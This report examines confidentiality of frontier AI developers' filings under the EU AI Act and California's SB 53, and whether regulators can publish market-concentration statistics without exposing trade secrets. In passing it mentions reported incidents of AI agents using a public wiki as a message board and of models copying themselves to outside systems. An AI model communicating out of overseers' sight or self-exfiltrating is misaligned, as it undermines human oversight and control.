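# Confidentiality of AI developers' filings with regulators and the publication of aggregate statistics

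## Regulators' files on AI developers and the measures of concentration

Two laws now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to give a government agency information that the public does not see. The agency is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, under the EU AI Act, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. A filing is any document, notification or report that an AI developer gives such a regulator, under a legal duty or on request.

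Outsiders have little to go on beyond what AI companies publish. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reviewed that material in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor. They found "systemic opacity in key areas" and argued that more transparency would help competition as well as accountability. Better information would let outsiders measure concentration, which is the share of computing power, revenue or users that belongs to the largest few companies. They would need only totals and shares, not the companies' documents. But a total over very few companies can reveal one company's figure, which may be a trade secret.

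### Who files what

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties are heaviest for models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for that class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the July 2026 changes, gives the Act's current wording. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also report serious incidents and give the AI Office its technical documentation on request. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* add other documents, including the safety frameworks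 and model reports due under the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that did not sign the Code instead explain how they intend to comply. Companies submit all these documents through EU SEND, a secure upload platform. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine companies that do not comply.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, within 15 days of discovering it. Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments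 of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers submit both kinds of filing through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The volume of such filings may well grow. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Proposals in the Governor of California's announcement of 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

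### Why a company may claim a trade secret

The usual legal test has three parts. Information is a trade secret if:

1. it is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it;
2. it has commercial value because it is secret;
3. its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Article 2 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) sets out this test for a trade secret, and the AI Act's confidentiality article refers to that directive. California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act has much the same test in two parts, requiring that the information have independent economic value because it is secret and that reasonable efforts be made to keep it secret.

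Training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model, qualifies as confidential fairly easily if the company has never announced it. A rival can usually test the finished model. If it also knows how much compute the model took, it can estimate how efficient the company's training methods are and roughly what it would cost to catch up.

Whether user numbers are confidential depends largely on what the company has already disclosed. If a company announces its weekly users to the press, that figure is no longer secret, but the breakdown by country or by paying and non-paying customers may still be.

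Incident history is the hardest of the three to classify. A detailed account of an incident may show how a company monitors its models and where the monitoring failed, which is useful to a competitor and more useful to an attacker. A bare count of incidents contains hardly any of this. Companies mostly fear that a count will embarrass them, and it is arguable whether avoiding embarrassment counts as "commercial value". Recital 14 of the directive offers some support for the company's claim, since it treats harm to a holder's business or financial interests as a sign of such value, and lost customers are a financial harm. Still, the claim looks weaker here than for compute. In all three cases, marking a filing "trade secret" does not make it one, because the specific information must meet all three parts of the definition.

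### Two measures of concentration and two invented markets

Suppose a market has *n* companies, and *s*₁ is the percentage share of the largest, *s*₂ that of the second largest, and so on down. The concentration ratio for the top *k* companies is the sum of their shares:

CR*k* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ

CR3 is therefore the combined share of the largest three companies and CR4 that of the largest four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every company, but squares each share before adding:

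HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

With shares in percent, the index runs from near 0, for a market of very many tiny companies, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Some writers use fractions instead, which makes the maximum 1. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. A company with 40 percent of a market adds 1,600 to the index, while four companies with 10 percent each add a total of 400.

Two invented markets will serve as test cases for every publication method discussed later. Their shares are not estimates of any real AI company's position. They could be shares of compute, revenue or users, since the arithmetic is the same.

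| Company | Market A: share (%) | Market A: share squared | Market B: share (%) | Market B: share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 40 | 1,600 | 70 | 4,900 |
| Second | 25 | 625 | 22 | 484 |
| Third | 20 | 400 | 5 | 25 |
| Fourth | 10 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth | 5 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 100 | **HHI 2,750** | 100 | **HHI 5,414** |

CR3 is 85 in Market A and 97 in Market B, and CR4 is 95 and 99, respectively. CR5 is 100 in both because each market has only five companies, so it provides no information.

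The two markets differ greatly for buyers and regulators. In Market A, the leader has a serious rival, and the third company is not far behind the second. In Market B, one company is more than three times the size of the next, and the other three are very small. CR4 differs by only four points between the markets, while the HHI is nearly twice as high in Market B. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value, about 3.6 for Market A and 1.8 for Market B. The HHI is therefore more informative, but it mostly reflects the leader's share, which when squared makes up 58 percent of the index in Market A and 91 percent in Market B.

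A vaguer statement, such as "this market is highly concentrated", also gives readers little information when there are so few companies. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at an HHI of 1,800. A market of five companies has an HHI of at least 2,000, the score when their shares are equal, so anyone who knows there are five companies can tell that the market is over the threshold before a regulator publishes anything.

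Measures of concentration depend on market shares, and calculating those shares requires the total for the whole market. A regulator that receives filings only from companies above a compute threshold knows the total only for those companies.

### What statistical disclosure means

In everyday legal use, to disclose something is to hand it over. In statistics, under the UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), a disclosure occurs when someone learns from released data something about another person or organisation that they did not already know. A table can therefore disclose a company's figure without containing it. The person who learns the information is called the intruder, whether they learn it on purpose or by accident. The guidance gives the examples of a journalist looking for a story and a colleague who happens to recognise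 someone in the output.

For company data, a competitor is the more troublesome intruder because it knows its own figure. Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019) give the simplest case in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs*. A statistical office publishes the total turnover of a sector with two companies, £1,000,000. Company A knows that its own turnover is £400,000, so it can subtract that from the total and learn that its rival's is exactly £600,000. If a third company raises the published total to £1,200,000, Company A can still subtract its own £400,000, but it cannot tell exactly how the remaining £800,000 divides between its two rivals. Griffiths and colleagues therefore put the minimum number of respondents behind any statistic at three, and they note that many data facilities set a higher minimum.

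Having three contributors only prevents a company from working out a rival's exact turnover. Company A still learns that neither rival's turnover is above £800,000, and if it has reason to think that one of them is very small, it can estimate the other's turnover quite closely. The Government Analysis Function treats a total as risky when few units contribute to it or when one unit dominates it, because either can let an outsider work out a value "fairly accurately". Totals for AI developers may well meet both conditions.

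Disclosure usually takes two steps. An intruder first identifies a respondent in the data, then learns one of its attributes. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate the steps with cancer statistics for the City of London, which has many offices and few residents. If a table shows one or two cases of a rare cancer, neighbours might recognise the patient and then learn the diagnosis from the table. Much of the protection that statistical offices give people consists of preventing identification, so that a diagnosis cannot be linked to a particular person.

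That protection is mostly unavailable for AI developers, because a well-informed reader can name most of the respondents from memory before any regulator publishes a statistic. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish its safety framework on its own website, and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The figures that need protection are each developer's compute, number of users and revenue.

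For some filings, however, the company's identity or the filing's existence is itself sensitive. It is known which companies could report a critical safety incident, but not which one has. If Cal OES published that it had reviewed one incident involving the theft of model weights, the company's identity is what would need to stay confidential. Both laws can also apply to a developer while its model is still in training, before it releases anything, so a rival may learn from the existence of a filing that a very large training run is under way.

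Regulators have a practical reason, apart from the law, to be careful about what they publish. Statistical offices protect respondents partly because they depend on them, and the Government Analysis Function says that without respondents there would be no statistics. AI developers cannot refuse a mandatory filing as a household can refuse a voluntary survey, but they have some say over how candid it is. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, reports of incidents with less powerful models, and a company whose figures have leaked through a published table has little reason to send them.

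### Documents, documents without names, and statistics

Arguments about opening up regulators' files often run together three acts that carry quite different risks.

Releasing a document lets the public read what the company wrote, except for any passages that the company or the agency redacts first. The risk is that the redactions miss something confidential. Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish themselves, but they must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it as far as they can, and must keep the full version for five years.

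A regulator can also release a document, or a row of data, with the company's name removed. This gives very little protection to one company among five, although it gives a good deal to a patient among millions. If the regulator published the five compute figures behind Market B without names, anyone who knew which company was the largest could match it to the largest figure. In Market A, an outsider might confuse the second company with the third, since their shares of 25 and 20 percent are close, but each of those two would recognize its own figure and could identify the other's by elimination.

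The third act is to release a statistic computed from many documents, such as a total, a CR3 or an HHI, which contains no passage from any filing. The trade secret test also applies differently to such a statistic. If the compute of five companies is summed, none of them knows the total, so none of them was keeping it secret. A company that objects to publication has to show that someone could work out its own figure from the sum, which depends on the arithmetic and on what that person already knows.

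English courts have dealt with a similar dispute. The Department of Health withheld figures on abortions after 24 weeks because some counts were in single digits and, it argued, could be used to identify the women. Griffiths and colleagues report that the High Court ruled for publication in 2011, on the ground that the figures, as statistics, were anonymous and no longer personal data. An AI regulator could borrow the case's distinction between a record and a statistic, but not the reason for the ruling, because the companies in a market of five well-known firms are not anonymous.

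SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents with "anonymized and aggregated information". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date of the first report. If the incidents reviewed that year came from only one or two companies, Cal OES could formally meet both requirements by omitting names and publishing only totals, but a competitor might still recognise whose incidents they were.

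## What the filings contain and what could be measured from them

To calculate market shares, a regulator needs the same figure, in the same unit, from every company, but most of what AI developers file is prose. The few useful numbers are in the EU documents, and companies keep most of those in their own records until the AI Office asks for them.

### What the AI Office receives without asking

The filing closest to a statistical return is the notification that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations of training compute. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. This information will usually be an estimate of the model's training compute.

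The European Commission expects providers to estimate compute before a large pre-training run begins, so the notified figure may be a forecast. Such an estimate can be good enough to show that a model exceeds the compute threshold but still be far from the final total. Article 52 does not require providers to update the figure when training ends.

Providers may also choose how to calculate the figure. One method starts from the model's design. For a typical language model:

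compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The other method starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × seconds of running × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 52 days at 40 percent of that peak. They perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A company that assumed 50 percent utilisation would report 4.5 × 10^25, a quarter more, for the same training run. An HHI computed from notifications would therefore partly reflect the companies' methods and assumptions.

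A provider can also argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the model no longer counts as a model with systemic risk. The number of notifications may therefore be higher than the number of such models.

Companies that follow the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice send two further documents. The safety framework describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks across its models. The model report applies the framework to one model and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. Both may contain numbers, such as test scores, but neither has a standard field for users, revenue or computing capacity. A regulator could count model reports by company but could not calculate market share from their contents.

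The European Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself to outside systems, among the serious incidents that must be reported. It also includes malfunctions that lead to death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights. These reports can be counted for each provider.

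### What companies keep until the AI Office asks

The better data are in the technical documentation that Annex XI of the AI Act requires. It covers the number of parameters, the compute and time used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must keep it up to date and hand it over on request. The Code's Model Documentation Form is a template for the same information, so a provider can fill it in without sending it to anyone.

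The compute figures in this documentation would be the best basis for a concentration measure, because they are for models already on the market. Parameter counts would be a poor basis, because adding them up across companies gives a total with no clear economic meaning, since a small model may have taken more compute to train than a larger one.

Energy figures will often not be independent of compute figures. A signatory that does not know its energy use commits to reporting an estimate, unless it lacks critical information about its compute or hardware. In that case, the signatory documents what is missing and the AI Office estimates energy use from the available compute data, according to the European Commission. If the AI Office used the same conversion rate for every company, each company's share of energy use would equal its share of compute. If some companies measured their energy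 use and others estimated it, the differences between their figures would partly reflect the different methods.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects, which do not include market size: protection of models against theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of use after release, and copyright. The AI Act allows such requests for checking compliance, and it is doubtful whether that extends to collecting data purely for a concentration statistic.

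The Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has said that it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether either received a formal request. Figures collected through these requests could easily leave out the market leaders.

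User numbers are harder to obtain because providers have no routine duty to send them to the Commission. They appear in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission applies when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if the model is below the compute threshold. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users.

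### California's two filings

An incident report to Cal OES has four required items, in the text of section 22757.13 reproduced by Counsel Stack:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain description;
4. whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

None of the four items in an incident report is a market figure. Cal OES could tabulate the dates and the answers about internal use directly, and it could sort the reasons into categories. The items do not include the developer's name, but Cal OES will presumably know who filed each report. At most, the reports could yield counts of incidents by developer, period and type.

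Even the counts need careful interpretation. Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism as developers, so two reports may concern one event. A developer may also file an amended report when it learns more. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, and its yearly report covers only incidents that it has reviewed. SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting requirement, and those rules need not require any report to California. If Cal OES did so, a developer that chose the federal route could disappear from the state's figures even if it had as many incidents as before.

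The other filing, the summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, has no prescribed numerical fields. Counting the summaries would show little, because developers can set their own schedules.

A concentration index could be calculated for incidents, but it would be very unstable. If one developer reports two incidents and another reports one, the HHI is 5,556. One more report from the first developer raises it to 6,250, while one more from the second lowers it to 5,000. A company may also have a high share because it has the best monitoring or the most candid lawyers.

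### Candidate measures

| Measure | Source | Unit | Coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU notification (routine); Annex XI documentation (on request) | Operations per model | Notification: models above 10^25. Documentation: nearly all general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Different methods and stages of training; omits compute for serving users |
| Training energy | Annex XI documentation (on request) | Megawatt-hours per model | Same as the documentation | Often an estimate based on compute |
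| Models above the threshold | EU notification (routine) | Models per provider | Models above 10^25 | No information on size; depends on what counts as one model |
| Users | No routine filing; Annex XIII criteria | Registered business users and end-users | Models that the Commission considers designating | Same person may use several services; misses use through other companies' products |
| Serious incidents | EU incident reports (routine) | Incidents per provider | Providers of models with systemic risk | Small numbers; depends on detection and candour |
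| Critical safety incidents | California incident reports (routine) | Incidents per developer | Developers above 10^26 | Small numbers; possible federal substitute |

The table does not include revenue, the usual basis for market shares. A company's status as a large frontier developer shows only that its revenue passed SB 53's $500 million threshold.

### Why compute shares can mislead

The filings cover the compute used to train models, which can differ from the compute a company owns. A company also uses chips to run finished models for customers and to try out ideas that never become products, and it may rent its chips. If five developers train similar models in data centres that belong to two cloud companies, their training compute will look evenly spread even though ownership of the hardware is highly concentrated.

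Adding up the compute of a company's models can also count some of it twice. Under the European Commission's guidance, a model's total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a company uses one private synthetic dataset for two models, the compute used to generate it counts toward both totals. A regulator calculating a company total would have to find and subtract the overlap.

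Counting models has a different problem, which is that the company with the largest share can change depending on whether products or models are counted. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells later versions under new names. If hypothetical company X had released six products from one pre-training run, and company Y had released three products from three separate runs, X would have 67 percent of their combined products but only 25 percent of their models.

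Outsiders often cannot tell which releases share a training run. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, encountered this problem when it looked for the summaries of training data that providers must publish. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Google covers broad model families in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not tell whether Sol needed its own. The Commission acknowledges that the answer may depend on technical details that are not public.

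If a company does not file, the calculated shares of all the others are too high. In the invented Market A, the true HHI is 2,750. Without the fourth company, which has 10 percent, the remaining four appear to have 44, 28, 22 and 6 percent, and the HHI rises to 3,272. In Market B, leaving out the leader raises the index only from 5,414 to 5,711. The second-largest company then appears to lead with 73 percent, so the published index would look plausible.

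There are several lawful reasons why a company's model might be missing from the EU files:

- The provider does not place it on the EU market.
- The provider placed it on the market before 2 August 2025 and has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This can include a version released today, if it comes from an older pre-training run.
- It is open-source and poses no systemic risk, which exempts the provider from keeping technical documentation for the authorities.
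- The provider developed it solely for scientific research.

Sources disagree about whether the Act's duties cover models still in development. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that the Act leaves a gap because its duties depend on placing a model on the market, and some of the models behind recent incidents were still in internal testing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from 2025, says the duty to notify already applies during development if the provider intends to market the model. The gap is therefore narrower than the commentary suggests, but the EU figures could still omit a model that a company never intends to release or use in a service.

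The two regimes cannot simply be combined to fill such gaps. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is over the EU threshold but below California's. The regimes also treat modified models differently. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run together with compute from later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a company that modifies a model could plausibly be a frontier developer in California without being a provider of that model in the EU. The incident definitions partly overlap, so adding EU and California reports together would count some events twice.

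Comparisons over time may also become unreliable. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If it raises the threshold, the filings will no longer cover smaller providers, and concentration will appear to rise when the change takes effect.

### How many companies file

The official pages give the number of signatories, which is not the number of companies that file. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code and one, xAI, that had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That total of 22 is lower than the roughly 26 signatories that Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025. The page does not explain the difference, though it says that some signatures may take time to appear.

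The list is both too broad and too narrow for a study of the most powerful models. It includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but also much smaller, more specialised companies that may never train a model above 10^25 operations. It omits Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, but AIAL found a published training summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, which suggests that the AI Office's files on Chinese providers may be incomplete.

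The Commission does not appear to have published the number of notifications it has received. The Act requires a list of models with systemic risk, but this would only partly show how many providers there are, since one provider may have several models. In 2025 the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed such models, and more recently it has said that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. California's Cal OES portal page does not include the number of filers. California may well have fewer developers in scope than the EU because its threshold is higher, but the official pages don't provide enough information to confirm this.

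### What outsiders can already estimate

Any published figure would add to a good deal of existing public information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, maintains a database of models with estimates of their training compute. It bases these estimates on company statements where they exist, and otherwise on hardware, model size, training data or performance. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations. Tech Jack Solutions, a company blog, later credited Epoch with a count of 12 "notable" models in April 2026. If the blog repeated the figure correctly, the count must use a narrower definition, since a model's past training compute does not shrink.

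These estimates are good enough to identify the likely leaders but not to calculate reliable shares. According to Epoch's documentation, even its "confident" entries have a margin of a factor of three in either direction, and its less certain entries have a margin of a factor of ten or thirty. Suppose an outsider's best estimate for the largest company in Market A is 40 units of compute. With a factor-of-three margin, the true figure could be from about 13 to 120. If the other four companies' figures were known and totaled 60, the first company's share could be from 18 to 67 percent.

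A regulator with complete documentation could replace that range with a fairly accurate number and determine which releases belong to the same model. It could add almost nothing about who owns computing hardware, because the filings do not cover ownership. Public data on this are also thin. Epoch estimates that its 2025 survey of AI supercomputers covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity.

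The same public estimates help an intruder, such as a rival developer, by giving it a rough idea of its competitors' sizes. Sometimes the rival also has an exact figure for one of them. In 2024, for example, Meta published the pre-training compute of its Llama 3.1 405B model, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which anyone could subtract from a published total that included the model.

An incident can become public before any statistic that includes it. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September 2026 that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about this. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived. If it later published a count of one serious incident for that period, readers would already know which company had filed the report.

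## Confidentiality of documents held by the EU AI Office

Article 78 of the AI Act is the main rule that keeps AI developers' filings with the AI Office confidential, including compute notifications, technical documentation and incident reports. It has no provision that lets an authority disclose otherwise confidential information in a summary that identifies no company. Whether the AI Office may publish a concentration figure therefore depends on more general wording about what it may collect, keep and disclose.

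### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, and so the AI Office, along with the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify them, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, such as an outside expert. They must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, to protect five interests in particular. The table lists these interests, taken from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 78 Confidentiality*, with an example of how a statistic could harm each one.

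| Protected interest | Possible harm from a statistic |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets | A rival works out one company's compute from a total |
| Effective implementation of the Act, including inspections and audits | Companies file less candidly because they fear leaks |
| Public and national security | A count of model thefts alerts a thief that someone has noticed |
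| Criminal and administrative proceedings | A count of open cases warns a company that it is under investigation |
| Classified information | A total includes a figure that a government has classified |

Trade secrets lose this protection in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. These exceptions could help a whistleblower, but an agency would have to stretch them to justify publishing annual market statistics.

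Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk from AI systems and for exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Statistical offices, by contrast, collect data to produce statistics and often keep it for years so that they can correct and compare their figures.

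The other three paragraphs deal with sharing. Paragraph 3 restricts the disclosure of information that national authorities exchange in confidence, mainly about AI used by police, border and asylum authorities, so it has little bearing on developers' filings. Paragraph 4 leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This could in principle allow a regulator in the United States, but not the public, to receive an AI developer's EU filing.

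The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change these rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Articles 77 and 95 but none of the articles between them.

Article 78 began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Act's general starting date, because Article 113 lists it among the provisions that started early. The *Article 113* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows this correctly, but the site's *Article 78* page gives the general date, 2 August 2026. Model providers' duties also began on 2 August 2025, so Article 78 has covered every mandatory filing on a model that the AI Office has held.

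### Model documentation and professional secrecy

Two further provisions apply Article 78 specifically to filings about models. Article 53(7), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, covers technical documentation, "including trade secrets". Article 55(3) covers information from providers of models with systemic risk, including their reports of serious incidents. Article 52, which requires compute notifications, has no such clause, but Article 78 probably covers those notifications anyway, since they are information that the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks.

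Officials also have a personal duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They may not disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, their business relations or their costs. The duty continues after they leave their jobs.

Professional secrecy covers information in a regulator's files only if it meets three conditions, which the EU's Court of First Instance set in *Bank Austria* (2006), a case about the publication of a cartel decision. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at risk must objectively deserve protection. A developer's unpublished compute figure probably meets all three, but a total from which nobody can estimate any company's figure probably fails the second, because disclosing it seems unlikely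 to cause serious harm.

### Evaluations and fines

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules for when the Commission evaluates a model and when it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It took effect on 10 August, two weeks before the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.

In an evaluation, the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the provider's employees have, including its source code and weights. It can appoint outside experts, but must first assess their information security. The experts must keep what they learn confidential under Article 78 and Article 339, and the limits on requesting and keeping data also apply to them. The Commission must also consider whether they had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months, and it can dismiss an expert who fails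 to protect confidential information. To keep its tests secret from the provider, the Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record them.

Proceedings over a fine raise a harder problem. The accused company has a right to defend itself, but some of the evidence may come from its competitors. The regulation handles this in stages:

1. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the company can request access to the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted.
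2. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the other documents on the file without redactions. They may not be employees of the company, and they may not tell it what they have read.
3. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from these advisers. It must find that the likely harm to the company that supplied the document outweighs the document's importance to the accused company's right to be heard.
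4. Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask for a non-confidential version to show their client. The Commission may agree only if the client cannot properly defend itself without it.

Access never extends to the Commission's own internal and confidential documents. Advisers who take a job with the accused company or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. If several developers' compute figures were in the file, an economist among the advisers could calculate an HHI from them but could use it only in that case or related ones.

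The regulation also makes it risky for companies to mark everything as secret. The Commission can require them to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what each redaction removes. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. Even when a claim is valid, the Commission can disclose the information if there is an overriding interest in doing so. The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission can issue a reasoned decision setting a date for disclosure.

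These procedures do not cover routine filings. The AI Office could use a similar procedure for statistics by asking each company to explain how a rival might exploit a proposed total. It should not show them the total at that stage, because the companies it consults are also the ones most likely to use it to infer a rival's confidential data.

### What outsiders can request

EU citizens, and people or organisations based in the EU, can request Commission documents under Regulation 1049/2001 without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and after a second refusal can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court.

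The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of the document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. When it is unclear whether an exception applies, the Commission consults the company that wrote the document, but the company cannot veto disclosure. The Commission would probably release a compute notification only in heavily redacted form, without the compute figure.

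The EU courts' decisions on other regulators' files suggest what the Commission would have to show to refuse access to a document. It must normally explain how releasing that particular document would cause harm. But for some kinds of file, it can presume harm without examining each document. The Court of Justice accepted this for cartel files in *EnBW* (2014), partly because competition law has its own strict rules on who may see them. The Commission could now make the same argument about AI proceedings, since its July 2026 regulation contains similar rules.

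The argument is weaker for filings outside any proceedings. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report over the manufacturer's objections. The manufacturer had not shown specifically how the release would harm it. An AI developer that objected to the release of its model report might have to meet a similar standard.

In *LPN* (2013), the Court also required applicants who rely on an overriding public interest to point to concrete circumstances, so a general appeal to transparency would probably fail. A request that linked one model report to a known accident would be stronger than one that cited public concern about AI.

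In *Typke* (2017), the Court held that the right of access covers only existing documents, which include data that an institution can extract from a database with its existing search tools. An applicant therefore could not make the AI Office calculate an HHI. But if staff had already put one in an internal briefing, an applicant could request the briefing, and the Commission would need a reason to withhold the number.

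### What the Act makes public and what goes to competition authorities

The Act itself requires some information to be published, such as providers' summaries of their training data. The Digital Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that companies build on their own models, with some exceptions, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. When the AI Office finds that such a system breaks the rules, or when it makes a company's commitments binding, it must publish the decision with the names of the parties and any penalties. None of these publications has to include figures on compute, users or revenue.

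The list of models with systemic risk under Article 52(6) would be more useful for measuring concentration. If it included six models, three from one company, two from another and one from a third, anyone could calculate an HHI of 3,889 from each company's share of the models. The article does not require the list to include compute figures.

It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. Article 52 sets no deadline, and the Commission's page on the article links to its guidelines but not to a list. In September 2026, the Commission declined to tell a journalist which versions of models were available in the EU, according to a report by the German news site heise that Cornelißen cites. A published list could also leave out trade secrets, most obviously a model that a company has notified the Commission about but not announced.

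Article 74(2) of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, requires national market surveillance authorities to report every year to the Commission and to national competition authorities any information from their work that may be of interest for applying EU competition law. These reports are not a source of public statistics, because Article 78 still protects the information the authorities obtain.

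The yearly reports may also contain little about model developers, since national authorities write them while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Article 53 lets national authorities, as well as the AI Office, request a model's technical documentation. If a national authority did so and noticed something relevant to competition, it could arguably include it in its yearly report. Article 74(2) does not let a competition authority demand such information.

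### The data-centre database

EU law on data centres has the kind of provision that Article 78 lacks. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing power demand must report their energy and water use, among other things, to a European database. *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post from the barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, reproduces the relevant article. The article requires aggregates to be published for each member state and for the EU, and allows their reuse in official European statistics. It also makes the data on each data centre confidential and classifies it in advance as commercially sensitive under Regulation 1049/2001.

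The Commission has express permission to publish totals, but if a national total covers only two operators, each can work out the other's energy use by subtracting its own.

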